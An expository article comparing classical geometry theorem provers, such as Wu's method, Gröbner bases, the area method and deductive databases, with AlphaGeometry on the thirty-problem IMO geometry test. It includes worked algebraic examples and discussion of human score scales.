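# Classical geometry provers as baselines for AI results in olympiad geometry

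## The thirty-problem test and its human scale

A geometry theorem prover is a computer program that tries to prove statements about points, lines and circles. Researchers have built such programs since the 1950s. A widely used test is now a set of thirty problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship of school mathematics. The set appeared in January 2024 with AlphaGeometry, a prover from Google DeepMind that combines a rule-based engine with a neural language model. Trinh, Wu and colleagues reported in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024) that AlphaGeometry proved 25 of the thirty. The best earlier program, which used an algebraic procedure that Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, proved 10.

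Two other groups have since got much higher scores without a neural network. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran the 1978 procedure and solved 15 problems, or 21 with a rule-based engine running alongside it. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, solved 25 with a rule-based engine that added points to the figure at random, and 28 when they chose the points by a few hand-written rules instead. Depending on which score it is compared with, AlphaGeometry's 25 is fifteen problems ahead of the methods without a neural network, four ahead, level, or three behind. How much credit the neural network deserves and how fast machines overtook human contestants both depend on that choice.

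### What an olympiad geometry problem asks

The IMO began in Romania in 1959 with seven countries and now draws teams of up to six students from over 110. Contestants face six problems, three on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day, and must write complete proofs. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The IMO's *Regulations* allow rulers and compasses and ban calculators, protractors and computers. Markers give each solution a whole number of marks from 0 to 7, with credit for partial progress. About half the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one in twelve wins gold.

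The test set includes the first problem of 2008. In an acute triangle ABC, H is the orthocentre, the point where the three altitudes meet. The circle centred at the midpoint of BC and passing through H cuts the line BC at A₁ and A₂. The same construction on the other two sides gives B₁, B₂, C₁ and C₂. The contestant has to prove that all six points lie on one circle.

*Building geometry solvers for the IMO Grand Challenge* (2020), a field report on a summer's work at Microsoft Research, sketches a solution that uses only school geometry, although the steps are hard to find. The first step is to show that any two of the three pairs lie on a common circle. The circles around the midpoints of BC and CA both pass through H, and their common chord runs along the altitude from C. Therefore CA₁ · CA₂ = CB₁ · CB₂, so A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂ lie on one circle. The same argument works for the other pairs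 and gives three circles. The centre of each lies on the perpendicular bisectors of two sides of the triangle, so all three share a centre. Since they also share points, they are the same circle.

### Algebraic provers, synthetic provers and auxiliary points

Programs try to prove a statement like this in two ways. An algebraic prover gives the points coordinates, writes the hypotheses and the conclusion as polynomial equations, and computes whether the conclusion follows. Wu's method is algebraic and, as Trinh and colleagues acknowledge, can in theory decide every theorem in the thirty, so a failure usually means that the computer ran out of time or memory. Its output is a long calculation that gives the reader no insight into the figure. A synthetic prover derives one geometric fact after another from a fixed list of rules about lines, angles and circles. People can read its proofs, but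 the program may derive everything that its rules allow and still not reach the conclusion.

Often what it lacks is a point. An auxiliary point is a point absent from the problem statement that the prover, human or machine, adds to the figure to make a proof possible. The textbook case takes two lines:

- Given a triangle with AB = AC, prove that the angles at B and C are equal.
- Add D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now agree in all three sides, so they are congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.

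Olympiad problems can need several extra points. AlphaGeometry's proof of the third problem of 2015 uses three. For the second problem of 2019, *Building geometry solvers for the IMO Grand Challenge* describes how adding two points, where two lines of the figure meet the triangle's circumcircle again, reduces the problem to routine angle chasing. A program can't try every candidate, because a figure admits infinitely many further points and each one added gives the program more facts to process. AlphaGeometry uses a neural network to choose the points. Duan and colleagues used random choice and simple rules instead, so their result bears directly on what the network contributes.

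### How the thirty problems were chosen

Trinh and colleagues needed problems in a form that a program could read. They judged that Lean, a general-purpose language for machine-checked proofs, still needed a great deal of groundwork before it could state most olympiad geometry problems. So they adopted a narrower language from older geometry programs such as Java Geometry Expert (JGEX). A statement in this language builds the figure one object at a time and then names a goal. They translated by hand the IMO geometry problems since 2000 that fitted this language, which were about 75% of the non-combinatorial ones. Geometric inequalities and combinatorial geometry did not fit because their statements have a different form. They called the resulting set IMO-AG-30, which some later papers shorten to IMO-30.

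The thirty items come from 28 contest problems. According to the documentation page *imo_ag_30*, the original software could handle only one goal per statement, so the translators split the second problem of 2002 and the first problem of 2008 into two items each.

Translating a problem into a formal language can change its conditions as well as its notation. Duan and colleagues print the second problem of 2010 both in words and in their own formal language, which resembles AlphaGeometry's but also has names for lines and circles. In the contest text, the task is to prove that two lines meet on the circumcircle of a triangle ABC. In the formal version, the meeting point is K, the centre of the circle is O, and the goal is OA = OK. The contest text also places a point F on the segment BC and includes the condition that a certain angle is less than half the angle at A. The formal version omits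 the angle condition and allows F to be anywhere on the line BC.

Translation sometimes drops part of the question. The first problem of 2004 asks contestants to show that a point P lies between B and C. AlphaGeometry proved only that P, B and C lie on one line, which was all the translated goal required. Its proof did not use one of the hypotheses, and Trinh and colleagues present the result as a more general theorem, though they note that it does not guarantee that P lies between B and C. A strict marker might have deducted marks for that omission.

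The language a program uses can also make a problem harder for it. AlphaGeometry's language can refer only to points. *Building geometry solvers for the IMO Grand Challenge* illustrates the difficulty with the six-point problem. A solver with a points-only language cannot state that two circles are equal, so it must work through a complicated set of statements about which four points share a circle. This makes the last step of the human solution awkward, because that step shows that three circles are the same.

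### The human marks

To put people on the same scale, Trinh and colleagues divided contestants' marks by seven, so that a solution worth 4 marks counts as 0.57 of a problem. Adding up these fractions over the thirty problems gives the average number that a group of contestants "solves". Sinha and colleagues report 15.2 for all contestants, 19.3 for bronze medallists, 22.9 for silver and 25.9 for gold. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) repeats the three medal figures and also gives the averages on a larger set of fifty problems, covering all IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024.

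| Contestants | IMO-AG-30 | Average mark out of 7 on IMO-AG-30 | All fifty items, 2000–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15.2 | 3.5 | – |
| Bronze medallists | 19.3 | 4.5 | 27.1 |
| Silver medallists | 22.9 | 5.3 | 33.9 |
| Gold medallists | 25.9 | 6.0 | 40.9 |

The marks out of seven are calculated from the first column. With 10 problems solved, Wu's method is far below the average contestant, and with 15 it is almost level. The combination that solves 21 is between the bronze and silver averages, AlphaGeometry's 25 is between silver and gold, and 28 is above gold. The silver and gold averages are only three problems apart, so one problem matters. Duan and colleagues reject one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs as faulty, and the resulting score of 24 is almost halfway from 25 to the silver average.

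The last column shows that the selection favoured problems that people find easier. Bronze medallists earn 64% of the available credit on IMO-AG-30 and 54% on the full fifty, which implies 7.8 out of 20, or 39%, on the problems outside the thirty. Some of those problems date from after 2022, so the narrow language does not explain the whole difference. Still, "gold-medal level" on this test refers to an easier set of geometry problems than gold medallists actually faced.

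Trinh and colleagues call the comparison with humans approximate, and the differences in scoring do not all favour the same side. Partial credit favours the humans, because two contestants with half-finished solutions can together add up to a whole problem, while a program scores 1 for a proof and 0 for anything less. The average number of complete solutions per contestant therefore cannot exceed the figures in the table, and is surely lower. The two split problems make the comparison slightly less exact, because a program can prove one half and not the other, while a contestant has a single mark for the whole problem.

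The programs have an advantage over human contestants in that they start from a list of constructions a person has already prepared, while contestants have to work out the figure from ordinary prose. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* reports that people still translated the problems for its systems at the 2024 olympiad, and that the systems took from minutes to three days per problem.

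Contestants have an average of ninety minutes per problem, in an exam that also covers algebra, combinatorics and number theory. For the thirty test problems, Trinh and colleagues allowed the algebraic provers 48 hours each. Sinha and colleagues set a limit of five minutes on a laptop, and Duan and colleagues set one of ninety minutes on a machine with 64 processor cores. Provers with the same score may therefore have used very different amounts of computing.

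The comparison with humans also depends on whether a marker would accept the proofs. Trinh and colleagues sent AlphaGeometry's solutions to the geometry problems of 2000 and 2015 to the coach of the United States team, who recommended full marks for them. Wu's method may prove a theorem just as firmly with a page of polynomial algebra, but the human scale comes from markers who were reading arguments.

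### Baselines and the speed of progress

A baseline is an earlier or simpler method whose score is compared with a new system's. Without one, a score of 25 out of 30 shows that a program is good at these problems, but not how much of its success is new. Baselines are also easy to get wrong, because researchers have more reason to tune their own system than to spend weeks getting the most out of someone else's old software. A low baseline may therefore reflect a weak method or a poor run of a strong one.

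The baseline can also help measure the speed of progress. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has studied how long machines took to get from weak human performance to the best at a number of skills. Here the human range is the span from the average contestant's score of 15.2 to the average gold medallist's 25.9, or 10.7 problems. The traversal time is the time machines take to get from the bottom of this range to the top.

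AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) measures how long programs took to go from beating untrained people to beating a trained one at sorting photographs into categories. With five guesses per photograph, five untrained people had a median error rate of 19%, and the better of two trained annotators had an error rate of 5.1%. A program in the annual ImageNet contest first beat the untrained level in 2012, with 15.3% errors, and another beat the trained annotator in 2015, with 4.5%, so the traversal time is three years. Other skills took far longer. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts the time for that board game at over thirty years, and AI Impacts' other estimates are around fifty years for chess and twenty for the video game StarCraft.

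Those ranges begin with beginners or untrained people, while the range in olympiad geometry begins with the average IMO contestant, who is already among the best young mathematicians in their country. It covers only the upper end of human ability, which alone is reason to expect machines to cross it faster.

The lower date is often harder to establish. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that took up AI Impacts' question, notes that for some tasks researchers have tested programs only against experts, so the date when programs reached ordinary human performance is unknown. In geometry, estimates of that date have to rely on the baseline, which represents what machines could do before the new system. If Wu's method solves 10 problems, machines were well short of the average contestant until January 2024 and then crossed almost the whole human range in one step. If it solves 15, a procedure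 from 1978, at least when run on a modern laptop, comes within a fifth of a problem of the lower edge, and machines could have started crossing the range years or decades before 2024.

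## Wu's method and the algebraic provers built before 2024

Wu's method decides whether a theorem holds by repeatedly dividing polynomials. Wu began as a topologist. He recalls in *Selected Works of Wen-Tsun Wu* (2008) that he spent part of the Cultural Revolution learning and working at a computer manufacturer, saw how powerful the machines were, and began to think about applying them to mathematics.

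Alfred Tarski showed in 1948 how to settle any statement of elementary geometry mechanically, including statements about order, such as which of three points lies between the other two. But the calculations are so long that thirty years later, by Wu's account, computers had proved only very trivial theorems of elementary geometry. Wu excluded statements about order, which gave him a procedure that a person can carry out with pencil and paper.

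The 1978 paper reports no computer run. Wu wrote that the programming was still to be done, though he expected no difficulty with it. 1978 is therefore the date of the mathematical method, and any score for Wu's method on olympiad problems comes from a later program run on a much newer computer.

### From a figure to a list of polynomials

The first step is to give every point a pair of coordinates. Each relation in the figure then becomes an equation. These are some of the usual translations, as Buchholtz (2010) lists them in the lecture slides *Geometric theorem proving*, for points A = (a₁, a₂), B = (b₁, b₂) and so on:

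| In the figure | In coordinates |
|---|---|
| A, B and C lie on one line | (a₁ − b₁)(b₂ − c₂) = (a₂ − b₂)(b₁ − c₁) |
| AB is parallel to CD | (a₁ − b₁)(c₂ − d₂) = (a₂ − b₂)(c₁ − d₁) |
| AB is perpendicular to CD | (a₁ − b₁)(c₁ − d₁) + (a₂ − b₂)(c₂ − d₂) = 0 |
| AB and CD have the same length | (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² = (c₁ − d₁)² + (c₂ − d₂)² |

The second step sorts the coordinates into two kinds. Wu calls the freely chosen ones parameters and writes them as u₁, u₂ and so on. The construction then determines the others, up to a finite number of choices, as when a line meets a circle in two points. Wu calls these dependents and writes them as x₁, x₂ and so on, in the order the construction produces them.

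Moving everything to one side of each equation leaves a list of hypothesis polynomials h₁, h₂, … and one conclusion polynomial g. The theorem is now the statement that g is zero whenever all the h's are zero.

The third step, triangulation, rearranges the hypotheses so that the first contains only the dependent variable x₁, the second only x₁ and x₂, and each later one adds a single new dependent variable. Solving three linear equations in three unknowns by elimination works the same way. Geometric hypotheses can also contain squares and products of variables, so the elimination needs a form of long division that works for polynomials in several variables.

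This is pseudo-division. Take two polynomials g and f, look at both as polynomials in one variable x, and let c be the coefficient of the highest power of x in f. Ordinary long division would divide by c again and again, and since c is itself a polynomial in the other variables, fractions would pile up. Pseudo-division avoids them by first multiplying g by c as many times as the division requires, say s times. The result is an identity between polynomials:

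cˢ · g = q · f + r

Here q is the quotient and r is the remainder, which has a lower degree in x than f. For example, dividing x² by ux − 1 gives u²x² = (ux + 1)(ux − 1) + 1, so c = u, s = 2 and r = 1.

To triangulate, a program starts with the last dependent variable and looks for two hypothesis polynomials that contain it. It divides the one of higher degree in that variable by the other, then replaces the higher-degree one with the remainder. The remainder is zero wherever both originals are zero, so it follows from the hypotheses. This is the same idea as Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a connection reflected in the title of the online exposition *Euclid's Algorithm vs. Euclid's Geometry*. The degree in the variable falls with each division, so eventually only one polynomial contains it, and the program moves on to the variable before it.

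In the last step the program pseudo-divides the conclusion g by the triangular polynomials f₁, …, fₙ, beginning with fₙ and its variable xₙ, then divides the remainder by the next polynomial down, and so on to f₁. Putting the identities together gives

(a product of powers of c₁, …, cₙ) · g = q₁f₁ + … + qₙfₙ + r

where c₁, …, cₙ are the leading coefficients of the f's. Suppose the final remainder r is zero. For any figure that satisfies the hypotheses, every f is zero, so the whole right-hand side is zero, and so is the left. A product is zero only if one of its factors is. If none of the leading coefficients is zero, g must be, and the theorem holds for that figure. The inequalities c₁ ≠ 0, …, cₙ ≠ 0 are the non-degeneracy conditions, side conditions without which the theorem may fail, and the method produces them as it goes.

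### The diagonals of a parallelogram

*Automated Geometric Theorem Proving*, an introduction to Wu's method, uses the theorem that the diagonals of a parallelogram bisect each other. Let ABCD be a parallelogram whose diagonals AC and BD meet at E. Moving or turning the figure doesn't affect whether the theorem holds, so we can put A = (0, 0) at the origin and B = (u₁, 0) on the horizontal axis. The third corner, C = (u₂, u₃), is free. These three corners determine the fourth corner, D = (x₂, x₁), and the meeting point, E = (x₄, x₃).

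| Hypothesis | Polynomial that must be zero |
|---|---|
| AB is parallel to DC | h₁ = u₁x₁ − u₁u₃ |
| AD is parallel to BC | h₂ = u₃x₂ − (u₂ − u₁)x₁ |
| E lies on BD | h₃ = x₁x₄ − (x₂ − u₁)x₃ − u₁x₁ |
| E lies on AC | h₄ = u₃x₄ − u₂x₃ |

The conclusion is that E is equidistant from A and C. Expanding AE² − CE² and cancelling the squares of x₃ and x₄ leaves g = 2u₂x₄ + 2u₃x₃ − u₂² − u₃².

The list is almost triangular already. The only obstacle is x₄, which occurs in both h₃ and h₄. Pseudo-dividing h₃ by h₄ removes it:

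u₃h₃ − x₁h₄ = (u₂x₁ − u₃x₂ + u₁u₃)x₃ − u₁u₃x₁

The coefficient of x₃ still contains x₁ and x₂, and Wu's version of the triangular form allows only parameters there. The earlier hypotheses clear them out. Since h₂ is zero, u₃x₂ equals (u₂ − u₁)x₁, which turns the coefficient into u₁x₁ + u₁u₃. Since h₁ is zero, u₁x₁ equals u₁u₃, and the coefficient becomes 2u₁u₃. The triangular system is:

- f₁ = u₁x₁ − u₁u₃
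- f₂ = u₃x₂ − (u₂ − u₁)x₁
- f₃ = 2u₁u₃x₃ − u₁u₃x₁
- f₄ = u₃x₄ − u₂x₃

Now g goes through the divisions, last variable first.

1. Dividing by f₄ gives u₃ · g = 2u₂ · f₄ + r₁, with r₁ = (u₂² + u₃²)(2x₃ − u₃).
2. Dividing r₁ by f₃ gives 2u₁u₃ · r₁ = 2(u₂² + u₃²) · f₃ + r₂, with r₂ = 2u₁u₃(u₂² + u₃²)(x₁ − u₃).
3. The variable x₂ does not occur in r₂, so f₂ has nothing to do.
4. Dividing r₂ by f₁ gives r₂ = 2u₃(u₂² + u₃²) · f₁, and the remainder is zero.

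Putting the lines together and cancelling a factor of 2 gives the whole proof in one identity:

u₁u₃² · g = 2u₁u₂u₃ · f₄ + (u₂² + u₃²) · f₃ + u₃(u₂² + u₃²) · f₁

The identity proves AE = CE, and a reader can check it by multiplying out both sides, without knowing how anyone found it. The other half of the theorem, BE = DE, can be proved using the same divisions.

### What the side conditions exclude

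The leading coefficients in the example are u₁, u₃, 2u₁u₃ and u₃, so the proof holds whenever u₁ and u₃ are both nonzero. u₁ ≠ 0 means that A and B are different points, and u₃ ≠ 0 means that C does not lie on the line AB.

Both conditions are necessary. If the four corners lie on one line, with A at 0, B at 1, C at 3 and D at 2, all the hypotheses hold because all the sides are parallel. But the diagonals also lie on that line, so E can be any point on it. If E is at A, then AE is 0 and CE is 3. The coefficient that appeared halfway through the triangulation, u₂x₁ − u₃x₂ + u₁u₃, is zero exactly when the diagonals are parallel. The hypotheses reduce it to 2u₁u₃, so a parallelogram that satisfies the two conditions can't have parallel diagonals, and no third condition is needed.

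Textbooks leave unstated the conditions that exclude degenerate figures. In a 1982 paper, Wu gives the example of the theorem that the three altitudes of a triangle meet in one point, which is false if the vertices lie on a line and meaningless if two of them coincide. He argued that any traditional proof that cites earlier theorems should check, at every citation, that the figure is not an exception to the cited theorem. He thought this was practically impossible for a theorem of even moderate difficulty.

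Some of the conditions that Wu's method produces are not needed for the theorem to hold. Buchholtz works through Simson's theorem, which says that the feet of the perpendiculars from a point on the circumcircle of a triangle ABC to its three sides lie on one line. With A at the origin, B = (u₁, 0) and C = (u₂, u₃), the method produces the condition u₂ ≠ 0, among others, which excludes triangles with a right angle at A. Simson's theorem is also true for those triangles. The condition appears only because the calculation used one of two available equations to eliminate a variable, and using the other would have avoided it. An olympiad solution that omitted right-angled triangles would be incomplete, so anyone who wants a complete proof from Wu's method has to check the conditions and deal with any that the problem doesn't guarantee.

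The division can also show that a statement is false. One example in the 1978 paper is the claim that if three angles add up to 180°, then cos 2A₁ + cos 2A₂ + cos 2A₃ + 4 cos A₁ cos A₂ cos A₃ = 0. The remainder is −1, so the claim is false, and −1 is the correct value of the sum. A non-zero remainder does not always disprove a statement, because the hypotheses may describe several families of figures, with the theorem true in one and false in another. Wu's method therefore first splits the hypotheses into parts that cannot be split further. Wu counted a statement as true if it holds leaving degenerate figures aside, and he proved that this happens exactly when the remainder is zero on every part.

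### Gröbner bases

The Gröbner basis method, the main algebraic alternative to Wu's method, starts from the same polynomials. It replaces the hypotheses with a Gröbner basis, a set of polynomials with the same common zeros. Dividing any polynomial by this basis leaves the same remainder whatever the order of the divisions. The prover divides the conclusion by the basis and checks whether the remainder is zero, which happens exactly when the conclusion is a sum of multiples of the hypotheses. Deepak Kapur and others applied the technique to geometry in the mid-1980s.

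The practical difference lies in how the provers handle degenerate figures. Given only the four hypotheses of the parallelogram, a Gröbner prover correctly reports failure, because the flattened parallelogram satisfies all four and violates the conclusion. The user must add conditions to exclude such figures, usually by introducing a new variable t with the equation u₁u₃t = 1, which has no solution if u₁ or u₃ is zero. The conclusion then follows, because multiplying the identity from the worked example by u₁t² and applying this equation reduces the left-hand side to g.

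Buchholtz notes that the statements people give a prover often lack necessary conditions, which the program should ideally generate. Wu's method generates them. With the basic Gröbner basis method, someone has to supply the conditions beforehand, and if one is missing, the user can't tell whether the theorem is false or only lacks a condition.

### What the algebra cannot express, and what it costs

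Polynomial equations cannot express that one number is larger than another, so they cannot directly express that a point lies between two others, inside a triangle or on the shorter of two arcs. Olympiad problems often include such conditions. The theorem is often true without them, but not always. For example, the incentre of a triangle is the centre of the circle that touches all three sides from within. Equations can require a point to be equally far from the three side lines, but this is also true of the centres of the three escribed circles, each of which touches one side from outside and the extensions of the other two. If a statement holds for the incentre but fails for the other centres, the division leaves a remainder and the prover fails to prove a true theorem.

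Wu met this in his hardest example from 1978, Feuerbach's theorem that a triangle's nine-point circle touches its inscribed circle and all three escribed circles. The nine-point circle passes through the midpoints of the sides and the feet of the altitudes. Wu's version has six parameters and nine dependent variables. His hypotheses split into parts that correspond to the different circles, and he found that the theorem held for all of them after what he called a lengthy and tedious calculation. He did not try to determine which circles touched from inside and which from outside.

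Wu's method works over the complex numbers, while school geometry is set in the real plane. A theorem that holds for all complex coordinates also holds for real ones, so this difference doesn't produce false proofs, but the method can fail to prove a theorem that is true in the real plane. For example, if a segment AB is perpendicular to itself, then (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² = 0. For real numbers, A and B must then be the same point, but there are complex solutions in which they differ. Shang-Ching Chou, who helped turn Wu's method into working software, estimated that the difference rarely matters. Buchholtz cites a figure of perhaps 95% of interesting statements for which the real and complex answers agree.

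A more serious obstacle is the time and memory Wu's method can require. Every pseudo-division multiplies by a leading coefficient that is itself a polynomial, and the products can grow from four terms to thousands and then to more than the computer can store. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The polynomials in the parallelogram example stayed small because every equation was linear in its new variable, but circles introduce squared terms. When Sinha and colleagues reran Wu's method on a laptop, it either found a proof almost at once or ran out of memory.

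How fast the polynomials grow depends a good deal on the choice of coordinates. To prove Simson's theorem, Wu put the centre of the circle at the origin and needed ten equations, four of which contain squares because they place points on the circle. Buchholtz put a corner of the triangle at the origin and needed seven, only one of which contains the square of a dependent variable. Both versions are small enough to finish, but on an olympiad problem near the limit of the machine's memory, a similar difference could decide whether the prover succeeds, so a failure may come from the encoding alone.

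Finally, even a short algebraic proof explains little. The identity for the parallelogram would not help a pupil to see why the diagonals bisect each other. (Triangles ABE and CDE are congruent.)

### Theorem collections, the area method and JGEX

Programs followed within a few years of the 1978 paper. In *Basic principles of mechanical theorem proving in elementary geometries*, Wu set out the theory more fully, credited its underlying algebra to the American mathematician J. F. Ritt, and illustrated a computer implementation with two theorems. One was Morley's theorem, that adjacent lines trisecting the angles of a triangle meet at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The other was a theorem about conics that Wu had discovered himself.

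Chou's book *Mechanical Geometry Theorem Proving* (1988) collected several hundred theorems that his program had proved by Wu's method. This was strong evidence that the method worked on classical geometry, where the figure for a textbook theorem can usually be constructed point by point. It was weaker evidence about contest problems, because the book collected only successes, so readers could not tell how often the method succeeded.

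In the early 1990s Chou, Xiao-Shan Gao and Jing-Zhong Zhang developed the area method to produce readable proofs. It computes with geometric quantities instead of the coordinates used in Wu's method. The two main quantities are the signed area of a triangle, whose sign depends on the order of its corners, and the signed ratio of two parallel segments (Quaresma and Janičić, 2009, *The Area Method, Rigorous Proofs of Lemmas in Hilbert's Style Axiom System*). The program eliminates constructed points from the conclusion in reverse order of construction, using a lemma about areas or ratios for each, until only free points remain and both sides of the equation agree.

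Ceva's theorem shows why people can follow the result. Take a point P inside a triangle ABC, and let the lines from A, B and C through P meet the opposite sides at D, E and F. The theorem is that BD/DC · CE/EA · AF/FB = 1. A lemma of the area method replaces each ratio of segments by a ratio of triangles:

- BD/DC = area ABP / area CAP
- CE/EA = area BCP / area ABP
- AF/FB = area CAP / area BCP

Multiplying the three lines cancels every area. In *The Area Method*, Janičić, Narboux and Quaresma (2010) judge the method one of the most successful in the field, with proofs that are often very concise.

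The area method's weakness is that it only accepts theorems stated as a construction followed by a claim about the result. Many olympiad problems instead describe a figure, assume it has some property, and ask for a proof that it has another. A method that works with polynomials can add the assumption as one more equation, but to use the area method, someone has to find a construction that guarantees the assumed property.

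Between 2008 and 2011 Zheng Ye, Chou and Gao introduced JGEX, which combined several of these provers with a drawing program. The user builds a figure from a menu of constructions, picks a conclusion and chooses a prover. The options include Wu's method and a deductive database, which is a kind of synthetic prover. JGEX is free software, and in January 2024 *Open source prover in the attic*, by Zoltán Kovács and Alexander Vujic, described their efforts to bring it back into use. Sinha and colleagues, who used JGEX a few months later, complain that the few available implementations of Wu's method offer too few constructions and run more slowly than they should.

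Kovács and Vujic also work on GeoGebra Discovery, an experimental version of the GeoGebra program that many schools use, with algebraic provers built in. With Amela Hota, they tried it on the Náboj 2023 contest for teams of secondary-school pupils. *Solving Some Geometry Problems of the Náboj 2023 Contest with Automated Deduction* (Hota, Kovács and Vujic, 2024) gives solutions to selected problems and describes how hard each problem was to enter into the program. Because the problems were selected and the contest is easier than the IMO, the results add little to any estimate of how an algebraic prover would do on a full olympiad set.

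### Olympiad problems before 2024

By 2019 people who knew the field expected algebraic provers to do well on olympiad geometry, but could not point to a test. Commelin (2019) started the online discussion thread *geometry problems* for people interested in building an AI that could win IMO gold. In the opening post, he guessed that standard mathematical software could solve "a whole bunch" of the problems, but he didn't know whether anyone had tried it systematically. Miroslav Olšák, who was working on synthetic provers, replied that as far as he knew the algebraic methods were stronger than any synthetic approach. He doubted that any method a person could carry out would solve a large share of IMO geometry on its own, because the jury should be choosing problems that prevent it. He thought that if a computer could solve them, it would need large computations.

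A few days later Olšák reported results he had got from Peter Novotný, who had written a master's thesis on the question in 2004. Novotný had translated 17 IMO geometry problems from 1984 to 2003 into polynomials by hand and tried to prove them with Gröbner bases. He could prove none of them until he added non-degeneracy conditions, also by hand, and then he proved 11.

The jump from 0 to 11 has the same explanation as the parallelogram example, though these problems are harder. The translated statements allowed flattened figures, for which the conclusions failed, and the prover reported those failures. Once Novotný excluded the degenerate cases, the 2004 computer could solve nearly two thirds of the set. It is hard to determine how much of the credit is his. Choosing the conditions takes some understanding of the figure, though much less than finding a proof does, and Wu's method would have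 produced conditions without his help.

Olšák lists the six failures without giving reasons, but some look like cases where order matters. The first problem of 1985 is to prove that the length of one side of a quadrilateral equals the sum of two others. Coordinate equations give the square of a length, so they fix the length only up to sign, which makes a sum hard to tell from a difference. The second problem of 2002, which is to prove that a certain point is an incentre, may be another such case. Other problems may have been too large for the computer.

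In the same thread, the mathematician Patrick Massot questioned whether a brute-force calculation with Gröbner bases or the area method "really counts as AI". That question is reasonable for a prize, but whether a method counts as AI makes no difference to its value as a baseline.

Novotný's thesis is in Slovak, and few people seem to have known of it. In February 2020 Trieu Trinh, later the first author of the AlphaGeometry paper, asked in the thread whether there was a write-up, and other participants pointed him to the thesis. In the comparison that Trinh and colleagues published four years later, Gröbner bases solved 4 of the 30 problems (13%), compared with the earlier 11 out of 17 (65%). The problems and the amount of human help differ, but the gap is wide enough that anyone who knew the older figure had reason to look closely at how the provers in the newer comparison were set up.

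The older figure can't support much more than that. It comes from a conversation about a thesis and covers only 17 problems, which Novotný may have picked because they suited the method. It also overstates how well the prover does on recent olympiad problems. Novotný proved 9 of the 12 problems from before 2000, but 2 of the 5 from 2000 onwards, the period that the thirty-problem test covers. Two out of five is about as consistent with the one in three that Trinh and colleagues reported for Wu's method (10 out of 30) as with the one in two that Sinha and colleagues found.

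## Deductive databases and the algebra added to them in 2024

The engine inside AlphaGeometry descends from a synthetic prover, the deductive database (DD), which Chou, Gao and Zhang published in 2000, some years after their area method. A DD starts with the facts in the problem and repeatedly applies a fixed list of rules, adding each result to its facts, until nothing new appears. Gao had already described the software in 1999, in *Building Dynamic Mathematical Models with Geometry Expert*, as a program that listed every property of a figure that its rules could derive and gave a proof of each.

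### Facts, rules and the fixpoint

A fact consists of a predicate, which names a relation, and the points it applies to. In AlphaGeometry's notation, "cyclic a b c d" means that four points lie on one circle, and "cong a b c d" means that the segments ab and cd are equally long. A rule has the form "if P₁ and … and Pₖ, then Q", where the P's and Q are facts about unspecified points. For example, if FD = FE, G is the midpoint of DE, and F, G and D do not lie on one line, then FG is perpendicular to DE. To apply the rule, the program looks for points in the figure that meet all the conditions and adds the conclusion for those points.

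*Towards a geometry deductive database prover* (Baeta and Quaresma, 2023) describes the search. The program keeps a list of new facts, takes one at a time, applies every rule that can use it, and adds any result not already found to the list. When the list is empty, the program has reached the fixpoint, where no rule yields anything new. If the facts then include the theorem's conclusion, the program has proved the theorem. If not, the theorem may be false or the proof may need a rule that the program lacks, and the search does not show which.

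The search always ends because a finite number of points allows only a finite number of facts, but that number can be large. Ten points determine up to 45 lines, and an equality between two angles involves four of them, so there are about four million ways to write such an equality. Many of these express the same fact, because swapping the two sides or naming a line by different points on it changes nothing. A program's speed therefore depends heavily on how it stores facts. The search is very fast on easy theorems. Baeta and Quaresma report that JGEX reached the fixpoint for a school theorem about midpoints in 0.002 seconds.

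### Angles that do not depend on the picture

Suppose two circles meet at C and D. A line through C meets the first circle again at H and the second at F, and a line through D meets the first circle again at G and the second at E. Then GH is parallel to EF. In *Visually Dynamic Presentation of Proofs in Plane Geometry*, Ye, Chou and Gao (2010) draw four versions of this figure. The traditional proof is different for each, because two angles in the same circle may be equal or may add up to 180°, depending on where the points lie.

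Full-angles remove this difficulty. A full-angle ∠[u, v] is an ordered pair of lines, and one can think of it as the turn that makes u parallel to v. Since a line has no front or back, turns that differ by 180° count as the same. These rules then hold wherever the points lie:

- ∠[u, v] is zero if and only if u and v are parallel.
- ∠[u, l] + ∠[l, v] = ∠[u, v] for any three lines.
- Four points A, B, C and D, no three of them on a line, lie on one circle if and only if ∠[AB, BC] = ∠[AD, DC].

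With full-angles, a DD can prove the theorem about the two circles in four steps:

1. C, D, G and H lie on one circle, so ∠[GH, HC] = ∠[GD, DC].
2. C, D, E and F lie on one circle, so ∠[EF, FC] = ∠[ED, DC].
3. G, D and E lie on one line, so GD and ED are the same line. The right-hand sides of steps 1 and 2 are therefore the same angle, and ∠[GH, HC] = ∠[EF, FC].
4. H, C and F lie on one line, so HC and FC are also the same line. GH and EF make the same full-angle with it, so they are parallel.

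This proof covers all four pictures. The program also derives facts that the proof doesn't use, such as ∠[CH, HD] = ∠[CG, GD], and picks out the necessary steps afterwards.

School proofs often rely on an unstated assumption about the diagram. The usual proof that the diagonals of a parallelogram ABCD bisect each other uses congruent triangles and assumes that B and D lie on opposite sides of AC. Ye and colleagues remark that this "trivial fact" is harder to prove than the theorem itself.

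But full-angles also lose information. Todd (2022) points out in *A Method for the Automated Discovery of Angle Theorems* that they treat an angle and its supplement as the same, so they cannot express a theorem that depends on the difference. The incentre of a triangle causes the same problem here as it does for polynomials. Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024) explain in *Newclid*, a rewrite of AlphaGeometry's engine, that the definitions of an incentre and an excentre (the centre of an escribed circle) produce equivalent facts. Only the numerical drawing that accompanies the problem distinguishes the two points.

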